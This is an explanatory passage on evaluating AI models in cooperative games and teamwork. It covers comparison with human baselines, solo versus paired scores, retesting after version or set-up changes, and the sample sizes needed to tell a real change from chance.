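Evaluators also need data on how people play the same games, or they may treat behaviour that is normal in people as a fault in a model. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, the partner's strategy accounted for 96% of the variation in Claude 3.5's cooperation, 72% for GPT-4o, 32% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 18% for people, after setting aside the effects of the other factors. The chat models may have been more sensitive to their partners than people are, but the human figure is also lower because people differ from one another more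 than repeated runs of one model do.

In tests of teamwork, each model should also do the task alone. If one model solves 60% of tasks alone and 30% as a pair, and another solves 40% alone and 32% as a pair, their paired scores are almost equal, but the first loses half of its performance and the second only a fifth. Without the solo scores, evaluators could mistake skill at the task for skill at teamwork. They should publish both scores as well as the ratio, since a model that can do almost nothing alone has little performance to lose. If team members receive different information, a second solo run in which one model gets all the separate pieces shows how much of the loss comes from having to combine them.

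Evaluators should repeat the tests for every new version, because an old result may no longer describe the model that people are using. They need enough games to distinguish a real change from chance. For a cooperation rate near 50%, 100 independent games give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 400 games give about 5. Ten rounds with the same partner don't count as ten independent games, because each choice depends on what happened before.

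A change in the agent's set-up can matter as much as a new version of the model. A shop that gives its pricing agent access to competitors' past prices, or lets it act every minute instead of once a day, should test it again even if the model and the prompt are the same.
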